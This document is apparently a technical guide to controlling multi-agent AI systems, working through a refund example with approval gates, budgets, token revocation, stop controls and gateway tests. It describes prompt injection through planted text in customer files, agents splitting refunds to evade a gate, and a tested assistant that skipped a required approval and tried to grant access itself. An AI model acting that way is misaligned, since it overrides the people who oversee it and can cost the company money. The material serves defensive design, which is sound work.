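For reads and other calls that are safe to repeat, a counter that counts every attempt against the budget is enough. Zhu and Wang's full design is worth the trouble when several ledgers must keep spending while disconnected, or when agents need to move and merge budgets.

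## Placing approval gates

A budget of forty refunds blocks the forty-first, but it doesn't prevent mistakes among the first forty. Sometimes only the manager knows that a refund is a mistake, perhaps because she spoke to the customer that morning. An approval gate holds a call until an authorised person, or a rule set by such a person, permits it. The refund company could put a gate at the coordinator's plan, at the handover to the billing agent, or at the call to the billing API.

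### Plan, handover or call

| Where the work stops | What the manager can see | What she can't see | What gets past the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's plan | The whole task: 40 files, 40 refunds, 40 emails | The customer numbers and amounts the agents will end up using | Anything the agents do differently later |
| Handover to the billing agent | The coordinator's message | The calls the billing agent will make | Refunds that another coordinator requests |
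| Call to the billing API | The exact customer and amount | The reason, unless the gateway adds it | Only calls that bypass the gateway |

Misunderstandings are easiest to catch in the plan. If the coordinator intends to refund everyone who complained this month, the manager can notice before any money moves. But a plan only predicts what the agents will do. If a line planted in a customer's file later leads the billing agent to request $500, the manager can't detect that by reviewing the plan.

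Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a good reason to check the handover too. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action by comparing it with what the user asked for. Inside a sub-agent, the coordinator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the coordinator asked for looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task at the handover, while it is still clear that an agent chose it. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the result goes back, in case something the sub-agent read misled it, but this review only adds a warning after the calls have happened.

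Only a gate at the API call covers every path to a refund. The refund coordinator, the retention coordinator and, once a developer connects it, the public chat desk can all cause refunds. With gates at plans and handovers, someone would have to add a gate for every new connection, including those nobody knows about.

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for businesses, describes a case from testing his team's assistant. The assistant was supposed to file access requests for a person to approve. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. A gate on the request form would not have caught this attempt. In Vuppala's design, the application refuses any permission change that comes from the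 assistant.

Like any enforced limit, an approval gate has to be software outside the model. Muruaga warns that an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is no substitute.

### What an approval should contain

Suppose the billing agent finds a customer's claim for $180 and requests a refund of that amount. The manager may refund up to $200, so she can approve it, although it exceeds the $50 in her original request. Her approval should record:

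- **Action:** one refund through the billing API.
- **Target:** customer 6120, to the card the customer paid with.
- **Amount:** $180.
- **Task:** request 881.
- **Approver:** the manager, with the time and what the screen showed her.
- **Expiry:** 15 minutes after she approves.
- **Uses:** one.

In Muruaga's model, the approval is a token containing a hash of the action type, the target and the parameters. The gateway computes the same hash from the call it is about to make. If the billing agent has changed $180 to $500, the hashes differ and the gateway blocks the call. The token also expires, and it works only once and only in its own session. Muruaga tested each of these limits, and also tried tokens with different parameters, and the software rejected every attempt. He designed the attacks himself, so this mainly confirms that the software works as intended. Verifying a token added about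 0.01 milliseconds, so almost all the delay comes from waiting for a person to approve the action.

A single-use approval should still allow a safe retry. If the gateway repeats an identical refund with the same request key, the original approval can cover it, but a refund with a different amount or customer needs a new approval.

The approver must be authorized to approve the specific call. If a manager can approve only up to $200, the gateway should send a $500 request to someone with a higher limit. The gateway should look up the approver's limit in the company's records, because an agent could claim that anyone is a supervisor.

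The agent must also be unable to produce the approval itself. An agent that operates a web browser might click the "approve" button in the manager's signed-in session. Biometric Update's column accepts a signed-in session for routine requests, but for riskier ones it recommends something the agent can't supply, such as a passkey. A passkey is a cryptographic key that the manager's phone or computer uses only after she unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint.

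A passkey proves that the approver confirmed a request, but she may have misunderstood it. The gateway should write the approval prompt from the fields of the pending call. If the billing agent writes it, she might read "small correction for customer 6120" and approve $180 without seeing the amount.

### Scoring the impact of a call

Muruaga's model requires approval only for actions whose impact score exceeds a threshold, θ. The score is:

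I(a) = w₁ × ρ(a) + w₂ × Bl(a) + w₃ × Se(a)

Here ρ is how irreversible action a is, Bl is how much the action could affect, and Se is how sensitive the data is. Each is between 0 and 1, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights. Muruaga doesn't give weights or a threshold for this score, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. A $500 refund gets 0.6 for irreversibility, because the company can ask for the money back but may not get it. It gets 0.5 for extent and 0.3 for sensitivity:

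0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.51

The refund therefore needs approval. A $50 refund with an extent of 0.1 scores 0.39 and goes ahead.

Small changes to the weights can reverse the decision. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the $500 refund scores exactly 0.50, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so it needs no approval. Under those weights, permanently deleting one customer's record could also go ahead without approval. The deletion rates 1.0 for irreversibility, 0.1 for extent and 0.2 for sensitivity, but it scores only 0.48 because its small extent offsets its irreversibility. A separate rule that certain irreversible actions always need approval would avoid this.

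The company sets the extent for each kind of action when it deploys the system. Large and small refunds will get the same score unless the company defines them as different kinds of action.

Muruaga suggests having experts rank actions by seriousness, then using software to find weights that mostly reproduce their ranking. He also suggests that companies with records of past incidents can estimate the weights from those. For the threshold, he suggests a "false-autonomous rate" below 1% and an approval burden below 15%. If the burden means the share of calls that stop for approval, the manager's 120-call request could still produce up to 17 prompts.

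### Forty small refunds and a $200 gate

A simpler rule that requires approval only for refunds over $200 would let all 40 of the manager's refunds, $2,000 in total, go out without approval, because each is below that amount. An attacker who wants $500 could also avoid approval by taking it in ten refunds of $50.

An agent might split a payment without an attacker's help. If the gate blocks a $500 refund, the billing agent may try smaller ones to finish its task. Anthropic's Claude Code partly addresses this by counting blocks and escalating to the user after three in a row or 20 in a session. After a block, it also tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.

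A cumulative gate compares the threshold with a running total. The first four $50 refunds bring the total to $200, and the fifth has to wait for approval. If each approval resets the total to zero, the manager gets eight prompts, one for every fifth refund. At most $200 goes out unchecked between prompts.

As with a budget, the gateway should add each refund to the total when it reserves the money, not after the payment goes through.

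Which refunds the gateway adds together also matters. A total for each customer would catch ten payments to the same person but miss 40 payments to 40 people, which a total for the request would catch. Neither would catch a repeat submission under a new number, so the manager's overall limit still has to apply.

Muruaga scores each action separately for approval and limits each session with cumulative budgets. In one of his tests, the gateway refused a third transfer because the budget allowed two. But each session starts with new budgets, so splitting the refunds among 40 sessions would probably avoid the limits.

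### One approval for the whole list

The manager already knows which 40 customers she wants to pay. Asking her to approve each payment separately would interrupt her 40 times. Because each prompt would show only one payment, she might easily miss that the third and thirty-first were for the same customer.

Instead, the gateway can show her all 40 customer numbers and amounts, sorted, with the total at the bottom. She approves the list once, and the gateway stores the approval with a hash of the list. In effect, this creates 40 single-use approvals, because the gateway pays a refund only if the customer and amount match a row it hasn't used yet. A single approval for any 40 refunds would be much weaker, because the billing agent could pay one customer 40 times.

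If the list changes, its hash changes too, and the old approval doesn't cover the new version. That doesn't always mean starting again:

| Change to the list | What the gateway should do |
|---|---|
| Removing a customer who hasn't received a refund | Cancel that row and keep the others |
| Adding a customer | Ask the manager to approve the new row, and show her the new total |
| Changing an amount or a customer number | Cancel the old row and ask her to approve the replacement |
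| Changing a row after the gateway has sent the refund | Keep the original row and treat any further payment as a new request |

The last case matters if the manager approves a completely new list halfway through. If the new list includes 12 customers who have already received their money, the gateway must carry over their status or it could pay them twice.

The manager should get the list from her own records or check it against them, because planted text could have altered a list the coordinator compiled. Anything the agents discover later, such as the $180 claim, needs its own approval prompt because a batch approval can't account for it.

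### A request from three handovers down

Suppose the manager gives the task to the coordinator, which delegates to the billing agent, which starts a helper to make one payment. The helper is three handovers below the manager when it requests the $180 refund. She has probably never heard of it, so its name and the amount wouldn't give her much to go on. A useful prompt would contain:

| Item | What the manager sees |
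|---|---|
| Her original request | "Refund the 40 customers on my list, up to $50 each, and email them about it" |
| Chain | Manager, coordinator, billing agent, payment helper |
| Waiting call | Refund $180 to customer 6120 |
| Reason for stopping | $130 above her limit |
| Progress | 12 refunds paid, $600 in total |
| Source of the amount | The customer's claim, with a link to the file |

The gateway can use the task identifier to find out who should receive the approval request. The coordinator may carry the request but must not be able to answer it. If the manager is away, the request should go to a backup approver the company named in advance. If nobody answers before the deadline, the gateway should refuse the refund.

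While the request waits for the manager's approval, the $180 should stay reserved and the other helpers should continue. The agents above must also treat waiting differently from failure. If they retry a request that is still waiting, and the coordinator and the billing agent each allow three attempts, the manager could get nine requests for the same refund.

The helper agent's token may last only a minute, and the person approving its request might not answer until after lunch. If she approves, the helper should then get a new short-lived token, because an attacker who stole a token that lasted all afternoon could use it for that long.

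A lot can change during lunch. Before it pays, the gateway should check that:

- the manager hasn't cancelled the task;
- the retention department hasn't already refunded the customer;
- the money is still available;
- the approver still has the authority to approve this amount;
- the call still matches the approval.

### Approvals inside sub-agents in current software

Three widely used products handle these requests quite differently.

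In the **OpenAI Agents SDK**, a toolkit for building agents, a developer can require approval for a tool or write a function that decides from a call's arguments whether it needs approval. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, an approval request from a nested agent appears on the outermost run. The developer can also put separate gates on starting a sub-agent and on the tools inside it. The program can save the paused run, shut down, and resume the run later.

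The guide's sample prompt shows the agent's name, the tool and the arguments, so a developer would have to add the original task and the delegation chain. The `alwaysApprove` option keeps a tool approved for the rest of the run. If the manager chose it for a $50 refund, it would also cover a later $500 refund with the same tool. The saved run includes the application's own data, so developers should keep secrets out of it.

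**LangGraph.** LangChain, which develops LangGraph, calls a pause an interrupt. LangGraph saves the state and waits indefinitely, so the developer has to add an expiry time. Interrupts inside sub-agents work only if the developer sets up storage for the parent's state.

When the run resumes, LangGraph restarts the current step from its beginning. If the pause was inside a sub-agent, the parent's step restarts too. If a step pays a refund and then asks the manager whether to send the email, it restarts when the manager says yes and may pay the refund a second time. LangChain recommends putting actions like the refund after the pause or in a separate step, and rereading outside information after a long wait.

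The surrounding program passes in the answer, which can be just the value "true", and has to check who gave it. If a separate system handles approvals, LangChain advises developers to use the answer only as a sign that someone has returned, and to get the decision from that system. A changed request then needs a new job.

In Claude Code, sub-agents can inherit the main session's permission mode. Manual mode requires approval for most actions that change something, while `bypassPermissions` skips almost all prompts. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, if the main session uses `bypassPermissions`, auto mode or a mode that accepts file edits, every sub-agent does too, even if its own settings specify a stricter mode. Anthropic warns that sub-agents may behave less cautiously than the main agent, so inheriting `bypassPermissions` could give them full system access without approval.

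One exception is an explicit "ask" rule for a tool, which applies in every mode according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A company could set such a rule for its refund tool. It could also use a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can block the call. Hooks in the session's settings also run for sub-agents' calls.

Hooks can fail without blocking anything. Anthropic notes that on macOS and Linux, a hook script fails if it doesn't have permission to run. If a hook is part of a project's sub-agent file and the user hasn't marked the folder as trusted, Claude Code skips the hook, still runs the sub-agent, and reports the skip only in a debug log.

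All three products have their gates in the software that runs the agents, so another program with the same credential can call the billing API without triggering them. The refund company would still need a check at its gateway.

### How carefully people read prompts

An approval gate is useful only if the approver is paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier article. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

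An experiment in the same article provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

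Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers rejected only six of the commands it allowed.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. A manager might take more care with her own department's money. Even so, the testers missed so many obviously dangerous commands that relying on frequent prompts seems unwise.

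Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had used `bypassPermissions` or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`.

People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted a different approach, not because they saw a danger. Still, the higher rejection rate suggests that they read the plans, which supports showing the manager one list of 40 refunds instead of 40 separate prompts.

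A classifier could take over some routine approvals, but an earlier version that Anthropic tested missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Tying an approval to an exact call avoids this problem, because software can compare the fields without interpreting what the user meant.

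### Fewer gates or more

Permissions can make some approval gates unnecessary. If the billing agent can pay only the 40 listed customers, and at most $50 each, a manager who approves each refund is only confirming what she has already decided. If she had to approve every refund and then every email, she would get 80 prompts. Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in 20 after their fiftieth prompt, and 30 of hers would come after that point.

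If the testers' average rate of 13.6% applied to refunds, approval prompts would prevent about one bad refund in seven. Lowering the billing agent's limit from $500 to $50 would reduce the largest possible bad refund by 90%, and the limit would work equally well when reviewers are tired.

Permissions cover only what somebody foresaw, but a person can recognise a problem, such as an apology that admits legal liability, even if nobody wrote a rule for it. The strictest approach is to have a person approve each action by a powerful tool. AppOmni recommended this approach, called supervised execution, for ServiceNow's agents.

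Anthropic's experiment also doesn't show that rare, well-explained prompts are ineffective. Its testers were approving shell commands one after another. A reviewer might look much more carefully at one unusual refund a week with the customer's claim attached. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The evidence favours using permissions for everything software can check and saving prompts for decisions that need a person's judgement. The refund company could enforce the amounts and the list at its gateway, ask the manager to approve the list once, and send her only the exceptions. A fixed email wouldn't need a prompt. If she wants personal apologies, she could read all 40 drafts together before the mail agent sends any.

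## Stopping a chain of agents and testing the limits

An approval gate holds a single call. If the manager notices halfway through that the billing agent is paying the wrong people, she has to stop every call that could still follow from her request, including calls that agents have already handed to other programs.

### What keeps running

Suppose the company shuts down only the coordinator. Four things could still cause a refund:

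| What remains | How it causes a refund | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The billing agent's token | The agent keeps making calls | The gateway refuses the token |
| Tokens it passed to helpers | Each helper can pay by itself | The gateway refuses every token issued for this request |
| Queued and scheduled tasks | Another worker picks them up later | The company deletes them, and the gateway refuses any that it missed |
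| Refunds the billing provider has accepted | The provider pays without checking again | Only the provider can, if it allows cancellation |

Some systems are designed to keep agents running. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes one in which sessions continue after the user disconnects, and queued messages wait until their recipient is active again. The software in *CORAL* (2026) detects within five seconds that an agent has stopped unexpectedly and restarts it, so an operator who kills only the agent's process may soon find it running again.

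*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a coordinator signal its sub-agents to shut down when it shuts down. It also recommends time limits for agents that lose their coordinator, and caps on the number of sub-agents and their rate of calls. The caps matter because a misbehaving sub-agent may ignore the signal.

A message confirming cancellation doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that cancellation in MCP and A2A depends on the receiver's cooperation. Revoking an OAuth token also may not invalidate tokens derived from it or stop jobs that a service has already accepted.

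*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Some tools completed an action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the pause stopped one branch of the work while a parallel branch continued. A manager could therefore reject a plan after part of it had already been carried out.

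### Stopping the refund request

The company should start with the parts that the agents don't control:

1. The authorization server stops issuing tokens for request 881.
2. The gateway refuses every new call for that request.
3. The company deletes queued and scheduled tasks and tells the agents to stop.
4. The gateway asks the billing provider about refunds it has already accepted, and keeps their money reserved until it knows the outcome.
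5. Someone checks for anything still running.

Zhu and Wang's protocol similarly stops new authority first and then blocks the old authority at each receiving service. A refund can still go through between those steps, so the records have to account for it. In their small scripted tests, a scheduled action still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only stopped new authority. The action failed in both runs that also blocked the old authority at the receiving service.

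The protocol reports one of three results: the old authority can cause no further actions, it still can, or it is unknown whether it can. Waiting never changes an unknown result into a successful stop. The guarantee that no further actions will follow also depends on a complete list of the ways an action could happen.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a shutdown can interrupt unrelated work when task records are incomplete. If the company can't tell which queued refunds belong to request 881, it may have to stop the retention department's refunds too. The agents must not be able to change these records or the shutdown controls.

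### Three ways to withdraw authority

| Method | What happens when the manager cancels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Agents can continue until their tokens expire | Fast agents can do a lot in that time |
| Central revocation | The gateway looks up each token and refuses it | The gateway needs an up-to-date list |
| Cutting one link in the delegation graph | Only agents that depended on that link lose authority | The company needs an accurate graph |

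Suppose an agent is making 10 calls a second when the manager cancels, and its token is valid for another 5 minutes. Unless something else stops it, the agent can make up to 10 × 300 = 3,000 more calls. Twenty-five such specialists could make up to 75,000.

In the refund system, the gateway would refuse the next call once the cancellation reached it. Until then, the manager's limits would allow no more than 40 refunds. The 3,000 calls are a realistic concern when a service accepts any unexpired token without checking whether someone has revoked it.

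### Credentials that run out after a number of calls

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. After n calls, the agent has to request a new one, and the server refuses if someone has revoked the agent's authority. The agent can therefore make at most n calls after revocation, however fast it is.

He compared four strategies in a simulation of one agent making 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time:

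| Strategy | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|
| Wait for a 60-tick token to expire | 6,000 |
| Have the agent check its status every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Notify the agent immediately, with a 5-tick network delay | 500 |
| Limit the credential to 50 calls | 50 |

The results match his formulas exactly because the agent worked at a constant speed, so they mainly confirm the arithmetic. In a scenario with ten slower agents, immediate notification did best, averaging 14.9 unauthorised calls compared with 32.3 for a 60-call limit.

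The limit applies to each credential, so 25 specialists with 50 calls each could still make 1,250. It also doesn't restrict what those calls do, so 50 refunds of $500 each would cost $25,000. A slow agent could save its remaining calls for next week, so the credential still needs an expiry time.

With a 50-call limit, the agent must renew after every 50 calls. The refund company doesn't need the limit for its own agents, because its gateway can check every call. The limit might be useful for the outside mail firm, which may not be able to contact the refund company before each email.

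### VERA: cutting one link

The billing agent works for both the refund coordinator and the retention coordinator. If the manager cancels her request, the billing agent should still be able to work for the retention coordinator. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes that an agent keep its authority as long as at least one valid path of delegations connects it to a trusted starting point, such as the retention supervisor.

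If G is the delegation graph, e is the link that the company cuts, and A(G) is the set of agents with authority, the agents that lose authority are:

L(e) = A(G) \ A(G − e)

To calculate this, list the agents with authority before the cut, list them again with the link removed, and revoke those that appear only in the first list. Suppose the billing agent also has a payment helper:

| Link to cut | Who loses authority under VERA | Who loses authority if the company revokes everything below the link |
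|---|---|---|
| Refund coordinator to billing agent | Nobody | Billing agent and helper |
| Retention coordinator to billing agent | Nobody | Billing agent and helper |
| Both | Billing agent and helper | Billing agent and helper |

If the company cuts both links at once, the software has to remove both before it calculates which agents lose authority. If it calculates each cut separately, it finds both times that no agent does, and the billing agent keeps authority it should have lost. Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 combinations of cuts in random graphs and found that combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of them.

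They also replayed workflows built in LangGraph. In all 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid path, VERA preserved the agent, while revoking everything below the link cut it off. A revocation that stayed within one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed into another organisation. The workflows were controlled examples, so these counts don't show how often such cases occur in practice.

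VERA determines who should lose authority but relies on other software to deliver that decision. A gateway that hasn't received the decision will keep accepting calls. The rule also requires only one valid path, so a company that requires two approvals would need a different rule.

Keeping a shared agent running also creates the risk that a refund queued under the manager's cancelled request might go out under the retention department's authority. Zhu and Wang propose that each job record which authority it uses, and that moving it to another authority require a new authorisation decision for exactly the same action. If the billing agent is compromised, the company should revoke all of the agent's authority, whichever coordinator granted it.

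### Automatic cut-offs

A person may take minutes to notice a fault, so a company might let software stop an agent. An automatic cut-off also needs a fast way to withdraw the agent's authority. In Parakhin's design, a server scores each agent's behaviour and revokes all its credentials if the score falls below 0.4. He simulated five agents that suddenly began making 12 calls per tick. After the cut-off, they made about 2,951 unauthorised calls with tokens that lasted 3,000 ticks, but only 16 with credentials limited to 100 calls.

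Parakhin tested only one threshold in that scenario and didn't measure false alarms, which could easily outnumber real faults. Suppose the company runs 10,000 tasks a month and 10 go wrong. A cut-off that catches nine of them and wrongly stops 1% of the others will cause about 100 false alarms, so 92% of its stops will be mistakes.

If each false alarm costs $20 in staff time and each real fault would cost $500, the cut-off saves $4,500 a month and costs about $2,000. If tighter permissions have already reduced the cost of a fault to $50, the cut-off saves only $450. An attacker could also trigger it to interrupt refunds.

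*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that irreversible tasks, such as sending an external email, need stricter "liability firebreaks" than reversible ones. On that reasoning, the company could set a more sensitive cut-off for refunds and emails than for reading files. It could also first pause new calls instead of revoking everything, which would make a false alarm easier to correct.

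Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to question ambiguous requests. They warn that agents that carry out anything not clearly forbidden can quickly spread a small misunderstanding through a long chain. A question to the manager would be less disruptive than a shutdown, but it depends on a model detecting the problem.

### An acceptance test for the refund system

The company can test its gateway with a simulated billing provider that records every payment. Each test should start with a fresh copy of request 881. The tester should first submit a permitted $50 refund and check that it goes through, because a gateway that refused everything would pass several of these tests.

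| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope refund from a peer | Has the mail agent request a $500 refund to customer 7731, and submits it with the billing agent's credentials | The gateway refuses it, the provider receives nothing, and the log identifies the mail agent and the rule |
| Last $50 | Submits refunds from workers A and B at the same moment, for two unpaid customers on the list | One payment, one refusal and a balance of zero |
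| Lost reply | Has the provider pay a refund without replying, then retries with the same request key | The $50 stays reserved until the provider confirms, and there is only one payment |
| Reused approval | Submits the approved $180 refund to customer 6120, then submits it again with a new key | One payment, then a refusal |
| Revoked token | Revokes the billing agent's token for request 881, then tries that token, a helper's token derived from it and a queued refund | Three refusals, while a retention refund still goes through |
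| Trace to the manager | Gives a colleague one payment from the provider's statement and access to the logs | The colleague finds the manager's request and approval, every agent in the chain and the credential |

In the mail agent's test, the tester's program writes the request, so the test doesn't depend on getting a model to produce it. In the test of the last $50 in the budget, the refunds must go to different customers. Otherwise, the rule of one refund per customer could block the second payment and hide a broken budget counter. The tester should repeat this test many times with slightly different timing.

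The lost-reply test needs a second version in which the provider never receives the refund request. In both versions, the money should stay reserved until there is proof, as Zhu and Wang require. If the tester revokes a token while the provider is processing a refund, the payment may still go through. The log should then show that the provider accepted it before the revocation.

Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations also check whether unauthorised effects are still possible, even if no agent has caused them. The tester should therefore try to call the billing provider from each agent's machine without using the gateway, and confirm that every attempt fails.

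### Why the tests don't rely on fooling a model

The tester's program submits the forbidden calls directly to the gateway. If the tester instead planted text in a customer's file and waited for an agent to follow it, a cautious model might never make the forbidden call, and the system would appear to pass even if the gateway had no limit. For example, if planted text works once in 1,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that 100 attempts will never produce the call. This is why Muruaga inserted the attacker's call himself.

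Khan's results show that ordinary use can hide a fault. His scripted tests, which used no model, exposed the gap in approval pauses. When live models ran the unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. But on more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the gap didn't show. A team that tested only those tasks could have concluded that the pauses worked.

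Direct tests don't measure how often an agent would attempt a forbidden call, so the company can't use them to estimate its expected loss. That estimate requires separate trials with the company's own models, including planted text and ordinary requests. The ordinary requests would also show how often the limits prevent agents from finishing legitimate work.

The tests also miss calls that are permitted but wrong, such as an apology that reveals another customer's details to someone on the list. A simulated provider doesn't show how the real one handles request keys, late payments or cancellations, so the company has to check those with the real provider, using the provider's test service if there is one.
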